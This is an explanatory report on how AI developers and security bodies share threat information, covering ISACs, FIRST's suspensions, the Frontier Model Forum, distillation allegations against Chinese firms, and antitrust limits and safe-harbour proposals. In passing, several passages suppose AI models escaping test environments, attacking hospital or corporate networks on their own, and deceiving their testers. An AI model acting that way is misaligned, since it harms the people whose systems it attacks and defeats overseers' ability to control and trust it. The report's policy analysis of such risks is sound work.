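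Excluding small carriers also limits what the large companies can detect. When T-Mobile found signs of SIM boxes, devices that criminals use to send spam calls and messages, it told other telecom companies, which then found and blocked boxes on their own networks. A box may be on T-Mobile's network while the server controlling it is on another company's, and if that company is a small carrier outside the C2 ISAC, the members will see only part of the operation. Clancy accepted that the centre "won't be fully effective" until it has more members, but the centre had set no timetable for admitting them.

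In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, large companies in a competitive industry have the most to gain from sharing, and the founders fit that description. Their complaints are good evidence that members will hold back from a group they don't fully trust. But the founders made their case before the C2 ISAC started work in June, so it doesn't show that eight companies share better in private. Showing that would require comparing what the companies reported before and after the change.

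### The proposed AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre, the AI-ISAC, to share information about AI threats across all critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the government's AI testing office and the White House's cyber director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, but officials had not said exactly who could join.

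In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described a "pre-decisional memo" on the planned AI information-sharing centre, with several options and no timetable, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did, and to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". The large telecom companies created such a group three months later because they found a government-run centre too restrictive.

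There is no sign that the AI-ISAC has opened since then, and responsibility for AI security has become less clear. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report that called for CISA to be the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres. But when President Trump created an AI task force in October, CISA was missing from the public discussions about it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The task force told AI developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and in November it was discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*). Meanwhile, infrastructure operators were asking Congress to renew the law that protects companies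 when they share threat information (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing centre, doesn't think a new centre for AI threats is necessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing. A hospital under attack needs advice on the whole attack, whether or not the attackers used AI, and the health industry's centre knows how hospitals work. The IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats, ISACs already exchange information with one another, and the government can already send them what it knows.

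This argument is strong when the threat is criminals using AI to write better phishing emails. A hospital would gain little from getting the same warning from two centres, and a new body would take time to earn members' trust. But the IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since an AI-ISAC could compete with it for members and attention.

The argument is weaker when the AI system is the target or the cause of the harm. If someone finds a way to make several companies' models ignore their safeguards, the people who most need to know are the models' developers, not a particular group of hospitals or banks. The FMF gives six developers a channel for this, but Chinese developers, Mistral and xAI were outside it. An AI-ISAC could be useful if it reached developers that the FMF doesn't, or if it connected developers with the organisations that use their models. If it admitted only the FMF's members,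 it would mainly add a government presence, which made telecom companies share less.

### How far the analogy goes

The experience of ISACs applies best to attacks from outside. Hackers who want to steal one developer's model will probably try to steal others. A developer can easily warn the rest, and each would prefer the others to do most of the investigating. The hospitals, power companies and local governments that criminals attack with AI are in much the same position as other ISAC members.

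The small number of frontier developers makes other features of sharing centres harder to copy. An unsigned report could come from almost any member of a centre with thousands, but in a group of six, each recipient knows that it came from one of the other five, and details of how an AI model behaved may reveal which one. Anonymity would therefore do less to encourage a nervous developer to report a problem. And if one developer saw most of the serious attacks, its exit could affect the FMF in the same way that one agency's exit affected the government's scheme.

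AI developers also have to share a different kind of information. Once a bank knows the address of a malicious server, its software can block that server within minutes. A developer that learns of a new jailbreak may have to build a filter or retrain its model, and it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A report of the jailbreak may also contain working instructions for misusing the model. Honest recipients would obey a Traffic Light Protocol label against passing the report on, but one leak could cause much more harm than the leak of a server address.

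The most important difference is that in AI the threat may come from a member's own product, whereas a bank that reports malware is describing somebody else's crime. A developer that reports that its model helped a user plan an attack, or broke into another company's systems by itself, is admitting its own failure and might face lawsuits, lose customers or reveal what its unreleased models can do. Gordon and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a company's profits don't depend on whether its partner suffers a breach. That is hard to believe of AI developers, whose customers can switch to a competitor's model, so their incentive to stay quiet is probably stronger than in those calculations.

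Some ISACs have dealt with part of this problem, because their members also have to discuss weaknesses in products they sell. The car industry's centre brings together manufacturers and suppliers to share information about cyber threats to vehicles, and the health centre includes makers of medical devices. But a weakness in a car or medical device usually hurts people only if someone exploits it, whereas an AI system could try to break into another company's network on its own.

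The C2 ISAC's plan could suit AI in part. Its members intend to talk freely in private and then pass useful findings to the government. AI developers could do the same among themselves, and an AI-ISAC could send the results to hospitals and power companies. However, the developers would choose which of their own products' failures to pass on. An AI company has more reason to hide an attack by its own model than the telecom companies have to hide an attack by Chinese spies, so an AI version would need someone independent to check what the developers left out.

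## What happens when exclusion follows national borders?

A consortium sometimes excludes an organisation because of a dispute between governments, regardless of what the organisation has done. FIRST, the worldwide association of computer incident-response teams, suspended China's Huawei in 2019 and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has no nationality rule in its published criteria, but all six of its members are American. In 2026 some of them began using the FMF to catch Chinese companies copying their models.

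### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

An incident-response team handles cyberattacks for a company, an industry or a country. If criminals attack a bank in Kenya through a hijacked computer in Poland, the bank's team needs someone in Poland who will respond and get the computer switched off. FIRST helps these teams find and trust each other. By 2023 it had nearly 700 member teams from more than 100 countries, according to board member Serge Droz in Digital Watch's *CSIRTs*, a machine-made transcript of a conference panel. Droz said that the teams typically have no contracts about how to treat each other's secrets, so they depend on personal trust.

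In September 2019, FIRST suspended the telecom equipment maker Huawei. Earlier that year, the US government had put Huawei on a list of companies that US firms may not do business with. According to Udemans (2019), FIRST said it was complying with US export rules and regretted having to do so. It was unclear whether a threat report counted as an export of restricted technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2019). Udemans reported no allegation that Huawei had broken FIRST's own rules, and named Alibaba, another Chinese company, as a member. The suspension therefore followed the US list and did not cover every Chinese company.

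When the global cybersecurity forum FIRST suspended Huawei, the company lost access to other members' threat reports and an automated platform for sharing malware information, which could have slowed its security fixes, according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI suspended from global cyber-security forum, so what does this mean?* (2019), which drew on The Wall Street Journal. Slower fixes could also put Huawei's customers at risk, many of them outside both the US and China. FIRST asked for incident responders to be allowed to cooperate even under sanctions, and said it would work with Huawei and the US authorities to resolve any concerns.

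In June 2020 the US government made an exception for standards work, allowing companies to release some technology to Huawei without a licence while developing international standards, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020). US companies had asked for this because they needed to take part in writing the standards. A broader rule for security work took effect in March 2022. It restricted exports of hacking tools but broadly permitted incident response and the disclosure of software flaws, as Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains. The rule still included restrictions for certain countries and governments, and it did not necessarily settle Huawei's position, which came from a separate list.

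### The Russian and Belarusian teams

Kaspersky ICS CERT, a team at the Russian security company Kaspersky that deals with attacks on industrial systems, joined FIRST in November 2020 after what its *First things first* (2020) called a "rigorous assessment". Sixteen months later, in the weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST temporarily suspended the team. In *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2022), the company objected that the decision called into question the trust on which security work depends. It appealed to impartiality and open cooperation between experts from different countries, and asked for a discussion within FIRST.

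CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet that portrays FIRST as a tool of Washington, listed other suspended teams, including those of Russia's central bank, the telecom company Rostelecom and a subsidiary of Sberbank. It also reported that Belarusian teams were excluded. There is some independent evidence for one name on the list, the Russian team RU-CERT. The directory of TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams, lists RU-CERT as "Accreditation Suspended" in an entry dated 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion began. RU-CERT handles incidents for the whole Russian IT community, so its suspension could affect far more people than the loss of one company's team.

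Kaspersky did not repeat the reason FIRST gave. Droz said in 2023 that sanctions often stop members from working together and that FIRST has no members in some countries, probably because of sanctions. That suggests a legal concern like the one over Huawei. But condemnation of Russia was intense in the first weeks of the war, so FIRST's board may have had more than one motive.

Two other internet bodies refused Ukraine's requests to act against Russian networks. ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, and RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, both cited neutrality, according to the DNS Research Federation. ICANN's president replied that its mission did not extend to "taking punitive actions" or restricting access to the internet. The two bodies' choice differed from FIRST's because cutting off Russian addresses would have hurt millions of ordinary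 users, whereas FIRST was withholding confidential reports from specialists, some of whom worked for the Russian state.

It is unclear whether FIRST has readmitted any of these teams. TF-CSIRT's directory still lists RU-CERT as a full FIRST member since 2002, but the entry may be out of date. There are also no good public figures on whether the suspensions made attacks last longer or spread further.

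### Keeping contacts across political divides

Suspension is the most visible way for politics to block an exchange, but a team can also remain a member and receive very little. Dominioni and Hinkel (2025), in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, drew on interviews and surveys with national response teams from twelve countries, including Russia. They found that a government may avoid working with countries whose foreign policy it dislikes, or treat technical contacts as a matter of national security. Some teams share only if they get something in return, and some answer a request for help only once the attack has reached their own networks.

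The Asia-Pacific association of response teams, APCERT, has kept its members together despite a serious political dispute. Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau each have an independent team in it, with equal standing. Masae Toyama, who works for its secretariat in Japan, told the same panel as Droz that this was very unusual and that keeping the balance took deliberate effort. The members also hold a yearly drill, responding to an invented attack, in which they reveal few real secrets but learn whom to call. APCERT's members did not face the legal restrictions that FIRST faced with Huawei, so its example does not prove that such arrangements survive sanctions.

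### The distillation allegations

Distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers, is often legitimate. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. US developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products, and call it adversarial distillation when a rival does so anyway.

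According to Toner, the most detailed early evidence came from Anthropic. It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through more than 24,000 accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach within weeks, so an investigator looking at one account might see nothing odd. A company that spread its requests across several US developers would be even harder to spot, but those developers could uncover the pattern by pooling what they see.

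In April 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun working through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to find distillation attempts that broke their terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had originally accused (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that hid who the customer was, shared premium subscriptions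 among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a US company blocked them.

There is good evidence that distillation happened, but much less about how far it helped. The agencies called it the core of the companies' development strategy. Five months earlier, Toner had told the Senate that the evidence for Chinese distillation was strong, but that public information did not show how much it mattered. Toner added that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies kept up. Distillation can supply training data but cannot copy a whole model. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It also reported that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' figures measured distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. The US developers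 are the alleged victims and hold the account records, so outsiders have to rely on their word for much of this.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the day after the agencies made them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the US of a double standard. The technique is common, as the ministry says, but the accusation was about disguised accounts and broken contracts, and Google distilling its own models does not rebut that. Moonshot had separately denied distilling one of Anthropic's models.

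The ministry also promised countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, wrote that US developers may find direct distillation attempts fairly simple to stop, but that a company can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model.

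### A safety body with commercial interests to defend

The Frontier Model Forum published the brief *Adversarial Distillation* in February 2026 and lists it among its briefs on biological risks and the security of AI agents. The Forum has reasonable grounds for this grouping. Toner treats distillation as one kind of misuse among many, and developers detect it with much the same monitoring they use against scams and cyberattacks. A distilled model might also acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards.

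Any capable model without safeguards is dangerous, whether or not its developer distilled it. The alleged exchanges were a breach because of their commercial purpose. An academic could send a model the same questions for a research paper, and the company would probably not object. The FMF protects its members' revenue as well as the public when it helps them find customers who are building competing products, and it has not published a rule for separating these two aims.

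This could make the FMF stronger as a club. Members have a financial reason to contribute to an exchange that protects their products, and an expelled company would lose more than it would have when the FMF dealt only with safety. Under the compliance formula, a consortium can enforce more burdensome rules when membership is more valuable. The FMF could use that leverage to enforce safety rules, though there is no sign that it has tried.

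The FMF's work against distillation can harm its relations with outsiders. Suppose an engineer at DeepSeek found that one of its models had broken out of a test and attacked a hospital's network. Even a conscientious engineer would hesitate to admit this to a group of competitors that were tracing Chinese companies' accounts and had warned US authorities about those companies. Looking for distillation could also take staff away from other threats. Toner warned the Senate about this, giving the example of investigators who look for distillation instead of Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks.

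The same divide can leave American companies out. The agencies listed xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies had distilled, but xAI was not an FMF member in June 2026. Unless the FMF or one of its members chose to share what it had learned, xAI would have had to rely on its own monitoring and on the government.

### Chinese commitments and institutions

Chinese developers have made safety promises similar to those of their American competitors. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as did all the companies that now make up the FMF. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework and to work towards sharing information. Z.ai had not published a framework by July 2026, but neither had the French developer Mistral, so the failure was not limited to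 Chinese companies.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and more than a dozen other Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with close ties to the government. The commitments include testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting data and being open about risks. Like the FMF's entry criteria, they mostly concern processes.

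The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities and research institutes that represents China in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes. It made its international debut in Paris in February 2025. It could pass on a warning from a foreign government, but it has no publicly known arrangement for exchanging incident reports between Chinese and American companies.

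Several Chinese developers would probably pass the FMF's capability test for membership, because a model only has to beat those that were in wide use a year earlier. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would fail the documentation test as long as they had no published guidelines for managing frontier risks. The FMF could therefore refuse them under its ordinary criteria without citing nationality. None of them is known to have applied. If one published a good framework and applied, the FMF's response would show whether its members wanted to admit a Chinese developer.

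### What still crosses the border

There is no publicly known standing channel for sharing AI incident reports between Chinese and US developers. The Partnership on AI lost its only Chinese member when Baidu left in 2020. FIRST has had both Chinese and American members, but it handles conventional cyberattacks. Microsoft's early-warning programme still includes Chinese security companies on restricted terms, but it also deals with ordinary software flaws rather than AI incidents.

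Developers in each country can also read what those in the other publish. The FMF's briefs are free, and anyone may read the US agencies' distillation advisory. But publication is slow, suits only material that is safe for criminals to see, and gives a Chinese developer no private way to reply. Individual researchers may well have their own contacts, but a company can't base its emergency plans on contacts it loses when someone changes jobs.

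### Should there be a channel?

One objection to a channel is that reports could give the recipient sensitive information. An account of a failure may show what an unreleased model can do, and the recipient could use a working jailbreak. If China's 48-hour reporting rule for software flaws also covered flaws in AI models, a private warning to Alibaba could soon reach the Chinese government. Chinese companies have a similar worry, since American developers talk regularly to US officials. A channel might also reward the companies accused of distillation by treating them as trusted partners while the dispute continued.

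The case for a channel is that careful developers can't protect themselves from everyone else's accidents. If a Chinese model starts breaking into other companies' networks, some of those networks may be American, and the model's developer will probably be the first to know how to stop it. The same is true of an American model and Chinese networks. Droz compared incident responders to firefighters, who don't argue in front of a burning house about whose fault the fire is. The comparison works well for emergencies, when both sides want the same thing, but less well for routine exchanges, in which each side may suspect the other of looking for weaknesses to exploit.

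Companies will probably share less than would be best for the public. Suppose a warning would cut the chance of a serious accident at a foreign competitor from 2% to 1%. If the accident would cost the world $10 billion, the warning prevents $100 million in expected harm. But if the company that could send the warning would bear only $100 million of the accident's cost, its own expected benefit is just $1 million. It will stay silent if sending the warning would cost it $5 million in lost advantage. Governments have more reason to care about the full harm, though they may also value the lost advantage more.

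Much of the disagreement depends on which information would cross the border. Toner distinguishes between how a model is built and information such as test results or a company's reasons for thinking its precautions are adequate. She considers the first commercially sensitive, but argues that companies can usually disclose the second in some form without harming their competitiveness. She was arguing for disclosure to governments, auditors and the public, not to Chinese companies, but her distinction still helps separate the easier cases from the harder ones.

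| Information | How it could help a foreign developer prevent harm | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of how a model escaped a test environment | The developer can check its own tests for the same mistake | Some idea of the model's abilities |
| Warning that a foreign model is attacking a network | The developer can shut the model down | Very little |
| Working jailbreak | The developer can test its own safeguards | A way to misuse any model that is still vulnerable |
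| Signs used to detect distillation | Hardly at all | Advice on how to avoid detection |
| Model weights or training methods | Hardly at all | The means to build a competing model |

The items in the first two rows are the best candidates for a channel. A live attack is the clearest case, because the victim wants it to stop and the developer gains nothing from letting it continue. Reporting a jailbreak could wait until the sender had fixed its own models, though other developers might still be exposed. The items in the last two rows don't belong in a safety channel.

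An emergency channel could be as simple as a list of people at each developer who will answer at any hour, an agreed form for describing an incident, and a yearly drill like APCERT's. The FMF would be a poor host while its members use it to trace Chinese accounts. A response team in a third country might be more acceptable to both sides, but it would need a clear assurance from the US government that passing on a warning would not count as an illegal export. FIRST had no such assurance when it suspended Huawei in 2019.

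## What does the law allow a consortium to do to outsiders?

A consortium can usually choose its members and expel those that break its rules, but competition law limits this power because the members are often rivals. Courts are most suspicious of exclusion when a company needs membership to compete. An AI consortium's threat of exclusion changes conduct only if membership is valuable, but the legal risk of denying membership rises with its value.

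The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A single company can usually refuse to deal with another for almost any reason, but an agreement among competitors to refuse together is a group boycott and may be illegal. Courts treat the worst agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A company that wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its losses.

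### Four US cases

In the 1940s the Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that supplied each other with news and could not sell it to outsiders. A newspaper that competed with no member could join easily. If a member that competed with the applicant objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay a fee, which was more than $1.4 million for a New York morning paper. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that these rules broke the Sherman Act, even though newspapers could also buy news from other agencies. The Associated Press could still set conditions for joining, but it could no longer consider whether a new member would take business from an existing one.

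Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. The exchange ordered those firms to disconnect the lines and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court noted that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. The exchange's duty under federal securities law to police its members could excuse some exclusions, but not this one, because the exchange had neither told Silver the charges nor let him answer them.

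The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers jointly owned a wholesaler. Non-members paid the same prices, but only members received a share of the profits, worth about $10,000 a year to Pacific Stationery. The cooperative expelled Pacific without a hearing. Pacific said it was expelled because it also ran its own wholesale business, while the cooperative cited Pacific's failure to report a change of ownership. The Court decided that such an expulsion is not illegal per se unless the group has market power or controls something that competitors need and can't get elsewhere. Cooperatives need rules to function, and the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

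*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on a private safety code. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose code many state and local governments adopt as law, was considering whether to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel tubing, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. They won by 394 votes to 390. When a plastics manufacturer sued, Allied argued that it had only been lobbying, which antitrust law generally permits when the target is a government. Although Allied had broken none of the association's rules, the Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

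The *Allied Tube* case is a warning for the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. If they wrote a safety test that open-weight models could not pass, and customers or governments began to require it, the companies would need a fair process and good technical reasons to defend it.

### If the Frontier Model Forum turned a developer away

No court is known to have applied these cases to an AI safety consortium, but they suggest which facts would matter most if the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) excluded a company.

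| Fact | Helps the FMF | Helps the excluded company |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Customers can choose good models from many non-members | Members supply most of the models that customers want |
| Value of membership | The company can get similar warnings elsewhere | The company can't protect or sell its models without membership |
| Criteria | The FMF published them in advance and applies them to everyone | The board reinterpreted them for this company |
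| Procedure | The company received reasons and a chance to reply | Rivals voted in secret |
| Motive | Internal records discuss safety | Internal records discuss lost sales |

Suppose a developer with a strong model and a detailed safety framework applies to join, and the FMF refuses without giving a reason. The six members include the developers of the strongest public models, so a court might well find that together they have market power. But xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek built competitive businesses outside the FMF, and much of its guidance is free. A court would therefore probably use the rule of reason. The developer would have to show harm to competition, such as higher prices or less choice for customers, not just harm to itself.

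The FMF's published criteria would help it defend a refusal, although some of them are vague. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the lack of a published appeals procedure probably wouldn't make a refusal illegal by itself, but it would make it harder for the FMF to prove that it acted for safety reasons. An email in which a board member worried about helping a rival catch up would be much more damaging, because it would make the case resemble *Associated Press*.

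The answer could change if insurers refused to cover non-members or government agencies bought only from members. A consortium could then keep a developer out of part of the market by denying it membership. These outside penalties would make exclusion a stronger form of pressure, but they would also strengthen an excluded company's lawsuit.

### If it expelled a member for an unsafe release

Suppose a member releases a model that failed a test of whether it could help make biological weapons, and the other five vote to expel that member. The FMF would be in a stronger legal position if it had a written rule against such releases, gave the member notice and a chance to reply, and had treated earlier cases the same way. Its position would be stronger still if independent experts had judged the facts.

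The FMF also couldn't defend the rule simply by arguing that the public was safer because its members competed less. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which an engineers' society had prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The FMF could more plausibly argue that the rule benefits competition, because the FMF name helps customers choose careful developers and would be useless if careless ones could keep it.

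The FMF's legal risk also depends on the type of rule it enforces. Expelling a member for leaking a confidential warning is easy to justify, because the leak damages the exchange. A rule about when members may release their products restricts what they sell, and a court could regard it as an agreement to limit output. This kind of rule would do the most for public safety, but it would also carry the greatest legal risk.

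Going beyond expulsion would be riskier still. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the computing power that many developers need to train and run their models. If they agreed through the FMF to stop selling it to the expelled company, they would cut off something the company needed to compete. That is much closer to a classic boycott than ending the company's access to a mailing list.

Even a weak lawsuit could discourage the FMF from expelling anyone. The FMF's annual revenue of $3 million would not pay for many years of litigation against a company that trains frontier models, although its members could afford it.

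### The European Union

The EU's equivalent of the Sherman Act rule is Article 101 of its main treaty. In June 2023 the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it applies that article to cooperation between competitors. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts.

Under the Commission's guidance, a standards body will normally not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and access to it is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An open alliance can meet these conditions easily. The FMF could not rely on the first condition while it limits its working groups mainly to members. A body that doesn't meet every condition isn't automatically breaking the law, but the Commission would look at its actual effect on competition.

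The guidelines also cover information exchange, the FMF's main private benefit. An exchange can illegally shut out competitors if it puts companies outside it at a significant disadvantage, which is possible when the information is strategically important and the members cover a large part of the market. The FMF's six members may well cover enough of the market. It is less clear that jailbreak warnings are strategically important, since they help a developer avoid harm more than win customers. The risk would be greater if members exchanged release dates or prices, which the Commission treats with much more suspicion than technical information.

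The EU leaves somewhat more room than the US for arguments about public benefit. An agreement that restricts competition can still be legal if it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In a chapter on sustainability agreements, the Commission accepts that benefits to society can count if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers who bear the cost. Its examples of sustainability goals range from reducing pollution to protecting animal welfare, but do not include AI safety. An AI consortium could make a similar argument, since many of the people a safer model protects also use AI, but it could not be confident of winning.

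### Protection for sharing cyber threats

Companies worried about antitrust law in cybersecurity long before they did in AI. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission found that some companies were reluctant to share threat information because their lawyers had warned against it. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the two agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to "legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". But the agencies could speak only for themselves, so a state government or a private company could still sue.

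Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private organisations do not violate antitrust law when they share certain information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also limits other kinds of liability and restricts how regulators can use what companies share. Because it does not permit boycotts, a group of companies could rely on it to defend an exchange of warnings but not an agreement to keep a competitor out.

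Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has struggled to renew it since.

| Date | What happened to the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | It expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again, for several days |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal until 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extended it until 11 December 2026 |

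*Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) traces the first lapses of CISA 2015, and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the latest extension. The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), but a company deciding whether to send a warning during the first lapse could not have known that the renewal would be retroactive. On 8 December 2026 the House introduced another spending bill that would extend the Act (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

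Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to renew the Act until 2035, and a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee but is due to lose the chair in 2027. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that he wants any long renewal to include a ban on government pressure over social media posts.

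When the Act first lapsed, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that companies might share less. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call a year later that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Six AI developers that had only recently begun to exchange warnings might depend more on the law than his alliance, which already had contracts and years of trust between its members.

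### Does any of this cover AI safety?

The 2015 Act covers threats to computer systems and the information on them. Some AI warnings concern such threats. If a developer finds that a jailbreak gets its model to break into company networks, it could reasonably describe the jailbreak to its rivals as a cyber threat. But if it finds that a model gives dangerous advice about biological viruses, or has learned to deceive its testers, there may be no attack on a computer system, and the Act probably doesn't apply.

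Distillation is harder to classify. The Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. A distillation campaign that used stolen accounts could involve much more than that, but one that used paid accounts for a forbidden purpose might not. Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but would still add distillation explicitly. Just Security takes the stricter view that the Act does not cover current AI risks.

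A company can share information legally without an antitrust exemption. Telling a competitor how a safeguard failed is very different from telling it next year's prices, and a court would probably see the benefit. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a company's lawyers may not want to rely on a probable outcome in court, particularly when an engineer needs an answer within hours.

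Uncertainty about antitrust law seems to have made the FMF cautious. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The cooperation against Chinese companies that Bloomberg reported in April 2026 may therefore have been narrower than it sounded. Meserole was asking Congress for legal protection, so he had a reason to emphasise the problem. Commercial rivalry could also explain some of the members' caution.

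The two US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they began asking for views on a replacement, according to the American Action Forum. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

### Proposals for an AI safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects conduct that meets set conditions. In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to create one for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would cover risks well beyond cybersecurity, including biological weapons, models that escape human control, and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran when it seriously threatens national security.

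Schiff and Banks would let companies share information and help each other deal with the listed risks. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided that they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. In either case, a company sued over its conduct would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any purpose other than dealing with those risks was insubstantial. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to make the listed risks worse overall.

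The protection for delays goes much further than anything in the 2015 Act. Just Security gives the example of several companies that would each let the government examine a new model for longer than 30 days, but only if their competitors did too. If they agreed on a longer period, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output. Pledges to pause have the same problem. Lawfare reported that Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, and a joint pause is difficult to arrange without an agreement. The Just Security article is also advocacy, since its writers had developed a similar proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

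Critics worry that companies could use a safe harbour to collude. Imagine that three developers postpone a cheap new model for 60 days because of a biological risk, and keep selling their older models at higher prices. The delay may be profitable even if the risk is real. The bill puts the burden of proof on the companies, which is a serious safeguard. But the Justice Department would have to keep their notice confidential, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn there was an agreement to challenge.

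The political reaction has been mostly hostile. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senators had nevertheless secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

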